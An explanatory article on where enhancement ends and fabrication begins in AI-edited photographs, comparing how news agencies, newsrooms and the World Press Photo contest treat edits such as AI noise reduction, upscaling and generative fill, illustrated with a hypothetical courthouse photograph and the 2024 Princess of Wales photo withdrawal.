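# Where enhancement ends and fabrication begins in labeling AI-edited media

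## What editing does to a photograph, and what a label can say about it

Labeling AI-edited media means telling viewers that artificial intelligence made or changed a picture, video or recording. Social media platforms do it, news agencies and photo contests have rules about which edits they accept, and the European Union has passed a law requiring labels. A picture generated entirely from a typed request is the easy case. But most pictures that AI has made or changed began as ordinary photographs, and then a phone cleaned up the shadows or an editor removed a lamp post, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which changes count.

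Most people would allow enhancement but not fabrication. *Enhancement* here means an edit meant to make what the camera recorded easier to see, without changing what the picture shows. *Fabrication* means an edit, or a wholly generated image, that shows something the camera did not record. But software sold for enhancement can fabricate, and cameras do a little of both before anyone opens an editing program.

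### What the camera does first

Each detector in a camera sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that color of light. The camera's processor then estimates the two missing colors from neighboring pixels, a step called demosaicing. In a footnote to *Mobile Computational Photography*, Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) remark, half-jokingly, that a naive consumer may be shocked to learn that two thirds of the image "is made up". The fraction is correct, because the sensor records only one of the three color values at each pixel.

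The processor also replaces the readings of dead detectors with values from their neighbors, brightens the corners of the frame (where less light falls), and adjusts the white balance, rescaling the colors so that white paper looks white under a street lamp. Then it reduces up to 16,384 recorded levels of brightness to 256 or 1,024. Some of these choices are a matter of taste. Delbracio and colleagues note that manufacturers may tune the same camera differently by region, giving photos a slightly more vivid look in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

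Phones go further, because they usually combine several exposures into one picture. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes a feature that searches up to 150 frames of a group of people for one in which everybody looks right. If there is no such frame, the phone blends several to make one. The resulting portrait can show expressions that never occurred at the same instant, even though nobody has edited it.

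So there is no "unedited" picture to compare an edited one with. The closest is the raw file, which records the sensor's readings before most of this processing, but even a raw file needs software to choose colors and tones before anyone can view it. A rule about editing has to start from an agreed stage of the processing, usually the file the camera saved.

### Adjusting, estimating and inventing

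Edits differ in how far what the camera recorded determines the result. Brightening a picture is an *adjustment*, meaning that the program computes each new pixel value from a recorded one by a fixed rule. An adjustment can mislead, for instance by making dusk look like afternoon, but it cannot put an object on an empty pavement.

Noise reduction is already an estimate. At dusk, little light reaches each detector, and random variation shows up as speckle. Older programs average each pixel with others that resemble it. For AI noise reduction, engineers train a neural network on pairs of noisy and clean pictures until it can turn the noisy one into something close to the clean one. *CameraNet* (2019) describes an early network of this kind for night photographs. Every pixel still has a measurement behind it, but the measurement is poor, so the network fills in what is missing using regularities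 in its training pictures, and it fills in more when the scene is darker.

*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) explains that networks tend to invent content when engineers train them to make output look realistic, and not only to match the true pixel values. In its examples of AI low-light enhancement, a letter "i" became an "l" and a working QR code became unreadable. A user who sees "AI noise reduction" on a menu cannot tell from those words how the network was trained.

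AI upscaling, also called super-resolution, raises an image's resolution with a model that estimates detail the original lacks. Suppose an editor enlarges a face from 20 by 20 pixels to 80 by 80. If we ignore color and treat each original pixel as the average brightness of the 4-by-4 block that replaces it, the original supplies 400 measurements for 6,400 unknown values. A block that averages 100 could be sixteen pixels of 100, or eight of 50 and eight of 150 arranged as an edge, a stripe or a checkerboard. Knowing the average still leaves fifteen of the sixteen values in each block free to vary, or 6,000 across the whole face.

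Nearly all the solutions look like static. A model trained on photographs can discard those and keep the ones that look like faces, but many remain. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this by searching a face generator's output for sharp faces that shrink to a given tiny picture. From different random starting points, the program found visibly different people who all shrank to the same input. When 40 raters scored picture quality from 1 to 5 at eightfold enlargement, the program's faces averaged 3.60 and real high-resolution photographs 3.74, so a convincing face is very weak evidence of a correct one. When many faces fit the input, the training data tend to determine which kind a model produces. This generator produced white faces much more often than others (an outside analysis quoted in the paper put the share at 72.6 percent).

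Older upscalers had a different failing: they blurred details they couldn't determine. Engineers trained them to minimize the squared error of each pixel, and the best way to do that is to output the average of all the possible images. If an open mouth and a closed mouth are equally likely, the average is a smear, though the viewer can at least see that detail is missing. A generative upscaler outputs one possible image instead, and *Hallucination Score* (2025), a paper from the University of Waterloo and Samsung, warns that this image can be sharp, detailed and completely wrong, even changing text or a face's identity.

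Android Authority published eight versions of one person's face from the same algorithm, with small differences in the eyes, eyebrows and hairline. Masud and colleagues show an eye that went from brown to green at fourfold enlargement, a license plate whose "R" and "M" became "A" and "N", and the word "mail" turned into "mall". They picked some of their examples by hand, and they say that most invented detail only makes edges and textures crisper, without changing how one reads the picture. Invented detail also appears in products on sale now. In *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, Bhutani (2026) photographed a building across a park and found a faint pattern on its window panes that the real panes did not have. Small print in dim light came out as gibberish. According to PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026), the zoom sharpens animals and objects but leaves people alone.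 People in the photo may lose that protection if an editor later runs the same file through another upscaler.

Researchers have tried to measure the problem, but they define it differently. *Hallucination Score* counts wrong detail against an upscaler to the extent that a person would recognize it as anomalous, and accepts new texture that nobody would find out of place. That seems fine for holiday photographs, but in press photographs the changes nobody notices are the ones to worry about. *VHA* (2026) sets a stricter standard. An AI model writes questions and answers about both the upscaled picture and the true high-resolution one, checks each set against both pictures, and counts what the true picture does not support. Both methods need the true picture, which an editor with only a blurry frame does not have.

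Generative fill, which replaces or extends part of a picture with content from a generative model, belongs to *invention*. The user marks an area or extends the canvas, and may type a request. The model then generates new pixels for the gap, using the rest of the picture as context. Many such models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image emerges that fits the surroundings. PetaPixel reports that Pixel 11 users can upload a picture to Google's Gemini assistant, circle an area and ask for something to be added or changed. If a user removes a litter bin this way, the pavement that replaces it is conjecture, because the camera never recorded what was behind the bin. The result usually looks convincing because the paving on either side makes some fillings more plausible than others. A model that generates a whole scene from a prompt has no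 surrounding picture to use as context.

There is no sharp boundary between estimating and inventing. At extreme zoom, the measurements become so sparse that an upscaler does much the same thing as generative fill, but across the whole frame.

### One photograph and eight edits

To compare rules that different bodies wrote for different purposes, it helps to put the same edits to each. Imagine a phone picture of officers leading a woman out of a courthouse at dusk, with a few bystanders and a litter bin at the edge of the frame. Someone then does one of the following:

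1. corrects the brightness and white balance;
2. runs AI noise reduction;
3. enlarges the picture fourfold with AI upscaling;
4. blurs a bystander's face;
5. extends the frame with generative fill to fit a vertical layout;
6. removes the litter bin with generative fill;
7. adds tears to the woman's face;
8. generates a similar scene wholly from a prompt, without using the photograph.

Edit 4 differs from the others because it deliberately destroys recorded information and invents nothing. Edit 7 doesn't specify a tool, since either a model or a person painting by hand with a digital brush can add the tears.

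### Three tests that disagree

A *method test* classifies an edit by the tool used, for example by whether generative AI was involved. Its big advantage is that software can apply it, because an editing program can log which tools ran. A *content test* depends on whether anything in the frame was added, removed or altered. A *meaning test* depends on whether the edit changes what a viewer would believe about the scene.

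The meaning test probably comes closest to what people care about, but it takes the most work to apply. *MMFakeBench* (2024), a collection of visual misinformation, needed Photoshop edits that conflicted with the facts, not merely cosmetic ones, and ten volunteers had to select 550 such pictures from 7,693. The size of an edit is not a reliable guide to its effect on meaning. Researchers at Meta, quoted by the industry site Kaptur, warn that "even minor edits can significantly affect the content's meaning", depending on context.

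Take the litter bin (edit 6). It fails the method test, because generative AI removed it, and it fails the content test, because it was there and now it isn't. It passes the meaning test, since nobody's beliefs about the woman or the officers depend on a bin. (If the story were about protesters setting fire to bins outside the courthouse, it would fail that test as well.)

The added tears (edit 7) fail the content test and the meaning test whichever tool was used. The method test depends on the tool, so tears painted by hand pass it. A rule that looks only for generative AI would therefore flag the removal of the bin but not hand-painted tears, even though the tears invent grief.

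Upscaling (edit 3) is harder to classify. A method test covers it if the rule counts generative upscalers as generative AI, which rule-writers do not always specify. A content test based on objects does not cover it, because the same people and the same bin are in the frame, but one based on details does, because the model supplied part of the woman's eyelids and mouth. Under a meaning test, the answer depends on the model's output. If one corner of the mouth turns up, a frightened woman may seem to be smirking, and the editor cannot check the expression without a sharper picture of the same moment. Newsrooms have since faced this problem with AI-sharpened images of a shooting in Minneapolis.

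### Where a picture came from and whether it is true

A label that mentions AI describes a picture's *provenance*, which Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* defines as the source and history of a piece of content. Whether the picture is truthful is a separate question, which depends heavily on what the person who posts it claims it shows. Suppose the woman at the courthouse was a witness being walked to a car by the officers, and someone posts the unedited camera file with a caption that says she has just been convicted of fraud. The post is false, but the picture passes the method, content and meaning tests because all three check for edits and it has none.

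This is a common way to mislead people with pictures. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked claims up to late 2023, found that pairing images with false claims about what they depict was extremely common, while AI-generated images were very rare until shortly before the data ended. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024) found that out-of-context pictures were consistently the most frequent visual misinformation its fact-checkers handled. AI content has since become more common. In January 2026 the European Digital Media Observatory (2026) reported that 252 of 1,605 fact-checking articles, or 16 percent, concerned content that AI had created or manipulated, a record at the time. But recycled footage still circulates alongside AI-generated scenes, as Tuquero (2026) describes in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*.

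The mismatch runs in the other direction too. A wholly generated courthouse scene (edit 8) above the words "artist's impression" need not deceive anyone.

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) points out that pixels alone cannot establish where an image came from, because a sufficiently capable generator could reproduce an authentic picture exactly. Labels therefore have to draw on other evidence, such as signed metadata attached to the file. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain that Google would rather sort pictures by whether they come with verifiable proof of how they were made than into "AI" and "not AI". Both approaches classify pictures by origin, so a picture with a false caption could still come with valid proof of how it was made.

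People can also exploit the gap. Microsoft warns of attacks that make authentic content appear synthetic. Someone who wanted to discredit the courthouse photograph might only need to run a trivial AI edit on it, repost it, and wait for a platform to attach the label.

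## News agencies and the Princess of Wales photograph

News agencies, which sell pictures to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, seldom label edited photographs. If a picture contains an edit they forbid, they reject or withdraw it. In March 2024, five agencies withdrew a portrait of the British royal family because of edits that may well have been harmless.

### The withdrawal

Catherine, Princess of Wales, had abdominal surgery in January 2024, and by March the public had not seen her since Christmas Day. Rumors about her health and whereabouts spread across social media. On March 10, Mother's Day in the United Kingdom, Kensington Palace released a picture of her smiling with her three children, which it said Prince William had taken in Windsor that week. The picture had almost 50 million views on X by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press (AP) report *Why news organizations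 retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (Melley, 2024).

People who looked closely found inconsistencies in the picture. Melley gives the example of Princess Charlotte's left hand, which did not line up with her sweater sleeve. By early evening AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Getty Images had withdrawn the picture. Britain's national agency, PA, asked the palace for clarification and then also withdrew the picture over "concerns about the image", Melley (2024) wrote in a separate report.

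An agency withdraws a picture by sending a *kill notice*, which instructs clients to remove it from their systems. The agency cannot delete the copies itself, so a kill works only if clients act on it. AP wrote in its notice, "At closer inspection it appears that the source has manipulated the image," and added that no replacement would follow. AP did not call the picture a fake, and Melley notes that nobody was suggesting it was one. Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, was blunter in an interview a few days later, saying that the picture "clearly violated" the agencies' rules and that they had met to discuss it before sending the notices (Kindelan, 2024, *Kate Middleton photo fallout*).

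The princess apologized the next day. "Like many amateur photographers, I do occasionally experiment with editing," she wrote in a statement reproduced in *Kate apologises after five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo* (Tobitt, 2024). The statement did not identify the edits. She might have tidied a sleeve or combined faces from several frames, as some phones now do automatically. Either edit would be unremarkable in a family album, but many people wanted to know whether the picture was recent and whether she was well, and nobody outside the palace could rule out an edit that was relevant to those questions.

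AP's rules allowed an alternative to withdrawing the picture. If a source has manipulated an image in a way AP would not allow its own staff to, the caption must disclose it. To write that caption, AP would presumably have needed to know what the source did, and the palace declined to comment that Sunday.

Afterwards AFP stopped treating the palace as a trusted source. AP seems to have seen no need for new photo rules, since those on its standards page, *Telling the Story*, in December 2025 matched the ones in force when it killed the picture. Agencies were also trying out cameras that attach signed metadata to each picture under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from and what happened to it. Carson reports in *Seeing is no longer believing* that in late 2024 AP was field-testing Sony's version and Getty expected to test Canon's. Carson does not connect these trials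 with the royal photograph, and such cameras would not have helped much with a picture that an amateur took and edited at home.

### What the rules permit

The Associated Press's *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) prohibits digitally altering any element of a photo, except by cropping, conversion to grayscale, removing sensor dust and scratches, normal toning (adjusting brightness, contrast and color), and dodging and burning (lightening and darkening parts of a picture). Even these edits must be kept to the minimum needed for clear and accurate reproduction. The statement also prohibits toning that substantially alters the original scene, and blurring a background or darkening it until it disappears.

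AP also forbids removing red-eye. The Conversation reports that Getty allows it. Red-eye comes from the camera flash reflecting off the back of the eye, so nobody in the room saw red pupils, and correcting them arguably brings the picture closer to the scene. Since the correction misleads nobody, AP's ban makes sense only if the test is whether an edit changes the picture's content.

AP similarly does not want its own photographers to blur faces to hide a person's identity, and tells them to shoot a silhouette or a shadow instead. A senior manager can grant rare exceptions, but only after other techniques have failed. With a manager's approval, AP will distribute pictures in which somebody else, such as a government authority, has obscured a face, but it must state in the caption who did it. Other newsrooms differ on this, as the Online News Association's *Photos and video* points out, and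 some obscure faces themselves.

Reuters has relied much more on naming the tools photographers may or may not use. A copy of its guidance, *The use of Photoshop* (2015), permits sharpening by 300 percent at a radius of 0.3, but only on the whole picture. It forbids third-party sharpening plug-ins, and photographers should avoid third-party noise-reduction plug-ins unless a chief photographer is convinced they are using them properly. Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers* lists the eraser, the airbrush and paint tools, and the "auto levels" button as also forbidden. Reuters told CBS News that the cloning tool, which copies pixels from one part of a picture over another, is acceptable only for clearing dust.

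In 2015 Reuters also told freelancers to send only pictures that their cameras had originally saved as JPEGs, the finished files a camera writes after its own processing (The Baron, 2015). Photographers could still shoot raw files but could not develop them for Reuters. This removes much of the room for manipulation, but any processing the camera does before saving the JPEG counts as part of the original. On a phone, that can now include AI noise reduction.

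Lists of tools go out of date. The same Reuters guidance requires the caption to identify any multiple-exposure picture. Reuters presumably meant deliberate double exposures, but taken literally the rule would also cover most phone pictures, because phones usually combine several exposures into one image.

AFP forbids staging, manipulation or editing that would give "a misleading or false picture of events", according to The Conversation. The US National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) similarly considers it wrong to alter a photograph's content in a way that deceives the public, according to CUNY's *Photo Ethics*. Both rules depend on whether a change misleads people, so read literally, they would let a photographer remove a litter bin that had nothing to do with the story.

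AFP seems to be stricter in practice than that sentence. Chetwynd called the royal picture a clear violation even though no one had established that the edits misled anyone about anything important. This fits the findings of *Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014), a survey of media organizations for World Press Photo, which runs the best-known photojournalism contest. The organizations always treated adding or removing content in news and documentary pictures as unacceptable, regardless of their written rules.

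### Why agencies forbid harmless edits

A newspaper in another country might buy the courthouse photograph. Its editors were not there, and they may have no other picture to compare it with. With a flat ban, they don't have to rely on each photographer's opinion of what mattered, as they would if the agency let photographers remove things that did not matter.

The photographer's opinion could also be wrong, or turn out wrong later. Clients reuse agency pictures for years in stories nobody foresaw, and The Conversation notes that even family portraits of public figures become historical documents. A litter bin that meant nothing on the day of the arrest could matter if police later found a weapon in it.

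The rule can also be enforced without arguing about the photographer's intentions or what readers believed. A picture editor who suspects a deletion can ask for the camera's file and compare it with the submitted picture. If the bin is in one and not the other, the photographer has broken the rule. The Online News Association gives a further reason, warning that outlets that tolerate small edits risk being caught, and risk drifting toward edits of increasingly important things until their pictures lose credibility.

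The obvious objection is that the permitted edits can do more damage than the forbidden ones. Somebody could darken the courthouse picture until the officers are hidden and the woman seems to be walking alone at night. A tight crop could remove the officers altogether. A photographer could also ask everybody to go back inside and come out again more slowly. Any of these would mislead viewers more than removing a blemish from the woman's chin, yet AP lists toning and cropping as acceptable adjustments but not retouching the chin.

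In 1990, as computers were replacing chemical darkrooms, AP set out its policy in a memo that Nieman Reports reprinted. The memo accepted the "established norms" of photographic printing, such as burning, dodging and cropping, and ruled out any change to content. So AP took its list of permitted edits from what printers had long done, and nobody had tested which edits mislead people.

The agencies can fairly reply that they prohibit misleading toning and staging too. AP's ban on toning that substantially alters the scene would cover the blackened courthouse. AP does not stage or re-enact events, and its captions must disclose when someone has posed for a portrait. Reuters forbids additions, deletions and misleading the viewer. AP tells staff who are unsure about an edit to ask a senior photo editor before transmitting the picture.

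That answers the charge that agencies ignore toning, but the rules are still uneven. Removing the bin breaks AP's rule whatever its effect, while heavy toning breaks it only if an editor judges the change substantial. Campbell found the same vagueness across the industry, with "minor" adjustments allowed and "excessive" ones not. Cropping is the weakest point, since AP's only real protection against a misleading crop is its general demand for accuracy. Some misleading pictures will therefore be allowed while some harmless ones are rejected. This is a good argument for policing tone and crops more strictly, but a much weaker one for letting photographers remove blemishes, because clients would lose a guarantee they can rely on and gain only a slightly tidier picture.

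### Generative AI and the new editing tools

In August 2023, AP extended its old rule against altering photos to cover generative AI. Barrett wrote in *Standards around generative AI* that staff may not use it to add or remove any elements of a photo. AP also does not transmit AI-generated images that it suspects or knows to be false depictions of reality. It makes an exception when an AI-generated illustration is the subject of a news story, as long as the caption clearly labels it as such.

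The word "elements" is hard to apply to AI enhancement. A bin or a tear is an element, but it is much less clear whether the word covers the eyelashes an AI upscaler adds when it enlarges a face, or the texture AI noise reduction adds to a dark coat. As of December 2025, AP's photo rules mentioned neither technique, though its audio rules permit noise reduction by name. AP revised its AI guidelines in 2026, but MediaPost's summary, *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), covers work with text, such as translation, transcription and headlines, and not photographs.

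The New York Times, a newspaper rather than an agency, took a cruder approach in November 2026, when its photo department emailed its freelancers and told them not to use Photoshop 2027 or any later update on Times assignments. The order applies for now, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*. The department explained in the email that some features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can leave metadata identifying a photograph as AI-generated.

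The email did not name the features, but *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) describes some likely candidates. The new version of Photoshop includes generative upscaling, and its Remove tool now detects and deletes an object's shadow and reflection along with the object. Photoshop automatically writes a label into the file when someone uses certain generative tools, and users cannot turn this off.

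The Times's rule is a pure method test, since it depends on a program's version number. Freelancers who use Photoshop 2027 just to correct the white balance break the rule, even if last year's version would have produced an identical image. Still, the rule is understandable, because photographers can avoid adding content only if they know when their software is adding it.

### How the rules treat the eight edits

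The table applies these rules to the courthouse photograph. The AP column uses AP's photo rules as of December 2025 and its 2023 guidance on generative AI. The Reuters column uses Reuters' Photoshop rules, which predate today's generative tools. The last column is based on a literal reading of the AFP and NPPA statements.

| Edit | AP | Reuters | AFP and NPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightness and white balance | Allowed if minimal | Allowed, but not with "auto levels" | Allowed unless it misleads |
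| 2. AI noise reduction | Silent | Third-party plug-ins discouraged; silent on built-in tools | Allowed unless it misleads |
| 3. AI upscaling | Silent, unless invented detail counts as an "element" | Silent, unless invented detail counts as an addition | Depends on the result |
| 4. Blurring a bystander's face | Forbidden, with rare exceptions | Silent | Allowed unless it misleads |
| 5. Extending the frame | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the result |
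| 6. Removing the litter bin | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed unless the bin matters |
| 7. Adding tears | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 8. Generating a similar scene | Forbidden as a news photo | Forbidden as a news photo | Forbidden if it passes for the real event |

The agencies' rules are clearest about adding or removing objects. For all of them, it makes no difference whether a person or a model painted the tears, and AP and Reuters treat removing the bin the same way whether a photographer cloned it out or used generative fill. Their old rules about objects have therefore worked fairly well for generative AI.

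The gaps are at edits 2 and 3, where software estimates detail across the whole frame and no object appears or disappears. Comparing the picture with the camera's file is also less useful here, because the file is too blurred to show whether an upscaled face is accurate. A cautious news desk could reject every upscaled picture, and AP's general ban on altering content would probably support that decision. But a photographer who upscaled a picture in good faith, thinking of it as a kind of sharpening, could not tell from AP's list of permitted adjustments whether this was allowed.

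## World Press Photo's rules for contest entries

The World Press Photo Contest bans AI upscaling, while AP's rules leave open whether it is allowed. World Press Photo, the Dutch nonprofit that runs the contest, gives annual prizes for photojournalism and documentary photography. For the 2026 contest, 3,747 photographers entered 57,376 images, according to PetaPixel's *Over 70 Powerful Winners From the 2026 World Press Photo Contest* (2026). Judging takes weeks, so the organizers have time to obtain finalists' original camera files and have experts compare them with the entries. A news agency can't do that for every picture it sends out.

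### What the 2026 rules allow

The basic rule is a content test much like the agencies'. Photographers must not alter a picture by "adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people and/or objects". They may crop out extraneous details and clean away sensor dust or scratches on scanned negatives. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* lists forbidden changes from earlier contests, including removing shadows, small objects and marks on a person's body.

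World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* requires every entry to come from a camera and automatically disqualifies any entry that contains a generated image or uses generative fill. The contest used to have an Open Format category for more experimental work, and Domus' *World’s top photojournalism prize says no to AI-improved pictures* (2023) reported that the organizers extended the ban to it.

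Photographers may use AI enhancement if it does not significantly change the image as a whole, introduce new information, or remove information that the camera captured. The rules give noise reduction, automatic adjustments and object selection as examples of tools that may qualify. The organizers and the jury determine the limit for these tools.

Taken literally, the ban on new information would rule out all AI noise reduction, because the network always estimates part of its output. World Press Photo evidently means something looser, but in a 2025 briefing for entrants it showed a picture edited with Denoise as an example of added content that is "always unacceptable". So photographers can't tell from the tool alone whether an edit is allowed. They have to compare the result with their original and guess how strict the jury will be.

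The rule on enlarging leaves no such discretion. It bans all AI-powered enlarging tools and names Adobe's Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI. The stated reason is that these tools use generative models that introduce new information to enlarge and sharpen images. This fits generative upscalers better than older ones, which tend to blur images rather than invent detail. Still, a flat ban seems sensible, since a jury would rarely have a sharper picture to check an upscaled face against.

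The enlarging ban already appeared in a 2023 World Press Photo statement. It also applies to the 2027 contest, according to Graphic Competitions' *2027 World Press Photo Contest* (2026), a listing from December 1, the day entries opened.

The phone rule seems to be more recent. Phone pictures are eligible only if they were taken in the standard shooting mode, not with HDR, portrait mode, creative lighting effects or panorama mode. HDR (high dynamic range) usually merges several exposures so that a bright sky and a dark doorway both keep their detail. Portrait mode typically uses software to blur the background.

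World Press Photo gives no reason for the phone rule. Elsewhere, its procedures require every entry to be a single frame and a single exposure, which would explain the bans on HDR and panoramas. That requirement doesn't account for the ban on portrait mode, which is probably banned because software alters the background.

### How the contest checks finalists

Staff first check all entries for problems such as stitched images, multiple exposures and wrong dates. Six regional juries and then a global jury narrow the field, and World Press Photo asks the photographers still in contention for their original files. In 2026 it requested and studied these files between January 26 and February 22. Before the final round, the global jury receives the forensic findings on every remaining entry. By then 144 to 162 entries remain, with eight or nine in each of three categories in each of six regions.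 Some entries are stories or long-term projects with many photographs, but most of the 57,376 images drop out without anyone comparing them with an original.

The files photographers must send depend on the camera. A raw file is enough by itself. Anyone who shot JPEGs must send at least seven frames from the same series, including the entry, the three before it and the three after it. Phone users must also send seven frames, and must email the unedited picture straight from the phone. Photographers who used film must send unedited scans and a contact sheet. World Press Photo presumably asks for the extra frames because it is easy to edit a JPEG and save it again, but much harder to fake six neighboring frames that match. It eliminates any entry whose photographer doesn't provide the required files.

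Two independent analysts then load the entry and the original into Photoshop as separate layers and align them, as World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* explains. If they switch between the layers, a missing litter bin becomes obvious. Photoshop's blending modes bring out smaller differences. One mode subtracts one layer from the other, so identical areas turn black and altered ones stand out.

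The analysts also compare histograms, which chart how many pixels have each level of brightness, to see whether the photographer has lost detail by darkening or lightening the picture. Sometimes they brighten the original to see what was in the shadows. They view both images at full size, with one image pixel per screen pixel.

The analysts report to the jury. If a photographer has added, removed, rearranged or distorted a person or object, the organization excludes the entry and everything else that photographer entered, without a jury ruling. If the change is to color or tone, the seven members of the global jury decide whether it is significant. When the jury rejects one picture from a story, the others can still compete as single photographs if they are free of manipulation and were taken in the contest year.

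How the analysts classify an edit can therefore matter a great deal. The jury would presumably get to discuss the edit if noise reduction only darkens a coat until its folds disappear, but the photographer could lose every entry if it gives the coat a pattern.

Entrants have little opportunity to defend themselves. If the analysts have technical questions, they email the photographer, who has 24 hours to answer, a short time for someone on assignment with a poor connection. World Press Photo tells entrants its final decision only after announcing the winners, and the procedures don't provide for an appeal.

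The file comparison cannot detect a false caption, so an outside research team also fact-checks the winners. The team may check whether the people named in a caption are in the picture, whether the event happened, and whether the place and date are right. The team could catch the caption that falsely says the courthouse witness was convicted of fraud.

Winners can later lose their prizes. Anyone who believes that a winner broke the rules can send written evidence to the executive director, who may order an independent investigation. A panel made up of the executive director, the chairs of the global jury and the relevant regional jury, and a specialist lawyer then has to reach a unanimous decision. If the panel can't agree, the executive director decides.

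### Earlier disqualifications

The contest's first rule on manipulation came into force in 2009, according to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*. In 2010 the organizers disqualified Stepan Rudik, who had won third prize for a sports feature. Rudik had cropped a horizontal picture to a vertical one and converted it to black and white, but he was not disqualified for either change, according to PhotoShelter's *This Contest Winner Looks Like a Movie Poster (And That’s Good)* (2014). In a later article, PhotoShelter explained that Rudik had burned, or darkened, the background until a foot disappeared. AP lists burning among its acceptable adjustments. Rudik's picture shows that a photographer can remove an object with a permitted technique, so prohibiting such removals takes a rule about content rather than a list of tools.

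Three years later, critics accused Paul Hansen of faking or heavily over-editing the picture that won the top prize. World Press Photo hired forensic experts and cleared Hansen. It then decided to require original files in the later stages of the 2014 contest, as Popular Photography's *World Press Photo Contest Overhauls Editing Rules Following Scandal* (2013) reported. (PhotoShelter dates requests for raw files to 2010, but World Press Photo dates the general requirement to 2014.)

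In 2015 World Press Photo disqualified up to 20 percent of the entries that had reached the penultimate round, TIME reported. Lars Boering, then the managing director, said that some photographers had removed small details to "clean up" a picture and others had toned an image so heavily that it materially changed.

Boering told All About Photo that this was the first year in which technicians checked every image, whereas the year before they had looked only at suspicious ones. Checking more pictures will turn up more violations, so the figure isn't evidence that photographers had become less honest.

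For its 2016 contest, World Press Photo published its first code of ethics, began to require the frames before and after a JPEG entry, and announced a five-year ban for anyone caught altering content twice, according to iMediaEthics' *No more fake photos*. It also introduced the current limits on processing. Colors may not differ significantly in hue from the original, and changes in tone may not obscure or eliminate information.

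In the 2016 contest, 29 of 174 finalists, or about 17 percent, failed, based on the counts in TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest*. The rules had just changed, so the small drop from 2015 is weak evidence of any change in photographers' behavior. Seven entries failed for cloning and 22 for extreme processing. The agencies' rules are looser on toning than on objects, but the contest checked for both and found about three times as many violations in processing.

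Some of the photographers apologized, and several said they had mistakenly sent a version meant for a gallery show. Boering was sympathetic, but warned them to be careful when sending work to news outlets.

The 2016 figures seem to be the latest to receive wide coverage. They predate Photoshop's generative fill by several years, so they don't measure how often AI edits appear among finalists now.

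### What a phone records

All of this depends on the file the camera saved. For a traditional camera, the raw file is a fairly good starting point, but a phone processes an ordinary picture much more before saving it.

The rules are therefore hard to apply literally. World Press Photo accepts only single exposures, yet it also accepts phone pictures taken in standard mode, which on most recent phones merges several exposures. The ban on HDR has the same problem. The rules don't specify whether it covers any picture in which the phone merged exposures to preserve highlights and shadows, as many phones now do automatically, or only pictures for which the photographer chose a setting called HDR. The second reading is more plausible, because the first would exclude most of the phone pictures that World Press Photo apparently means to allow.

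Comparing files doesn't solve this. Suppose a photographer zooms in on the courthouse from across the street, and the phone's software invents some of the woman's eyelashes before saving the picture. The original and the entry will both contain those eyelashes, so the two layers will match. If someone else takes the picture with a traditional camera and upscales it in Photoshop, similar eyelashes will disqualify the entry. The ban on "all AI-powered enlarging tools" arguably covers the phone too, but the analysts would need another way to find out what the phone had done.

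Comparing the seven frames might help a little. If the lettering on a sign changes from one frame to the next, an analyst could notice that the software is adding detail the camera didn't record. But the same software processed all seven frames and could make the same mistake in each.

The color check also depends on the manufacturer. If a phone's maker has tuned it to produce vivid colors, analysts treat those as the "original colors" when they judge the entry. Two photographers could submit nearly identical pictures of the same sunset, and only the one who added the extra color afterwards would risk failing the check.

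Critics have mostly complained that the rules exclude too much. In *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, Glyn Dewis was surprised by the phone rule and argued that "a fair bit of ordinary, honest photography" falls outside the 2026 limits. In the courthouse photograph, for example, a single exposure at dusk might leave the officers' faces in shadow even though everyone on the steps could see them. An HDR picture might be closer to what people saw, but it would be ineligible.

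Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026) argues more broadly that many contests ban AI without distinguishing noise reduction from generative fill. This criticism doesn't apply to World Press Photo, which treats the two very differently. But the article also questions whether such bans can be enforced, which is a fair question for phone photos.

World Press Photo does not seem to have answered these critics directly. Its general defense is that audiences should be able to trust the winning pictures. It accepts that photography is a "creative interpretation of the world", in which lenses, exposure and flash affect the result, but it wants winning pictures to represent accurately and fairly what the photographer witnessed.

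That is a good argument against panorama mode, where someone walking across the scene can appear twice. It is weaker against HDR, because the phone usually takes the frames within a fraction of a second, much as it does in standard mode. The contest could instead prohibit particular results, such as a face assembled from several frames or detail supplied by a generative model, but photographers would then need to know what their phones do internally, which manufacturers don't always explain. The present rule is crude, but photographers can follow it while taking the picture.

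### How the rules treat the eight edits

The table applies the 2026 rules to the courthouse photograph.

| Edit | Treatment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightness and white balance | Allowed, unless the hue changes significantly or the toning hides something | Global jury |
| 2. AI noise reduction | Allowed to a limited extent, if it adds and removes no information | Organization and global jury |
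| 3. AI upscaling | Forbidden | Automatic |
| 4. Blurring a bystander's face | Apparently forbidden | Organization |
| 5. Extending the frame | Forbidden | Automatic |
| 6. Removing the litter bin | Forbidden | Automatic |
| 7. Adding tears | Forbidden | Organization; automatic if the photographer used generative fill |
| 8. Generating a similar scene | Forbidden | Automatic |

The blurred face is the least certain of these. Blurring distorts a person and removes information, so it appears to break the rule on content. But the contest's code of ethics requires photographers to obscure the identity of certain children, including victims of sexual abuse and children charged with a crime. The code mentions protecting people "either when photographing or in the caption", which suggests that photographers should use a silhouette or an unusual angle, as AP tells its staff to. The rules don't explicitly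 say whether a photographer who didn't do this may blur the face later.

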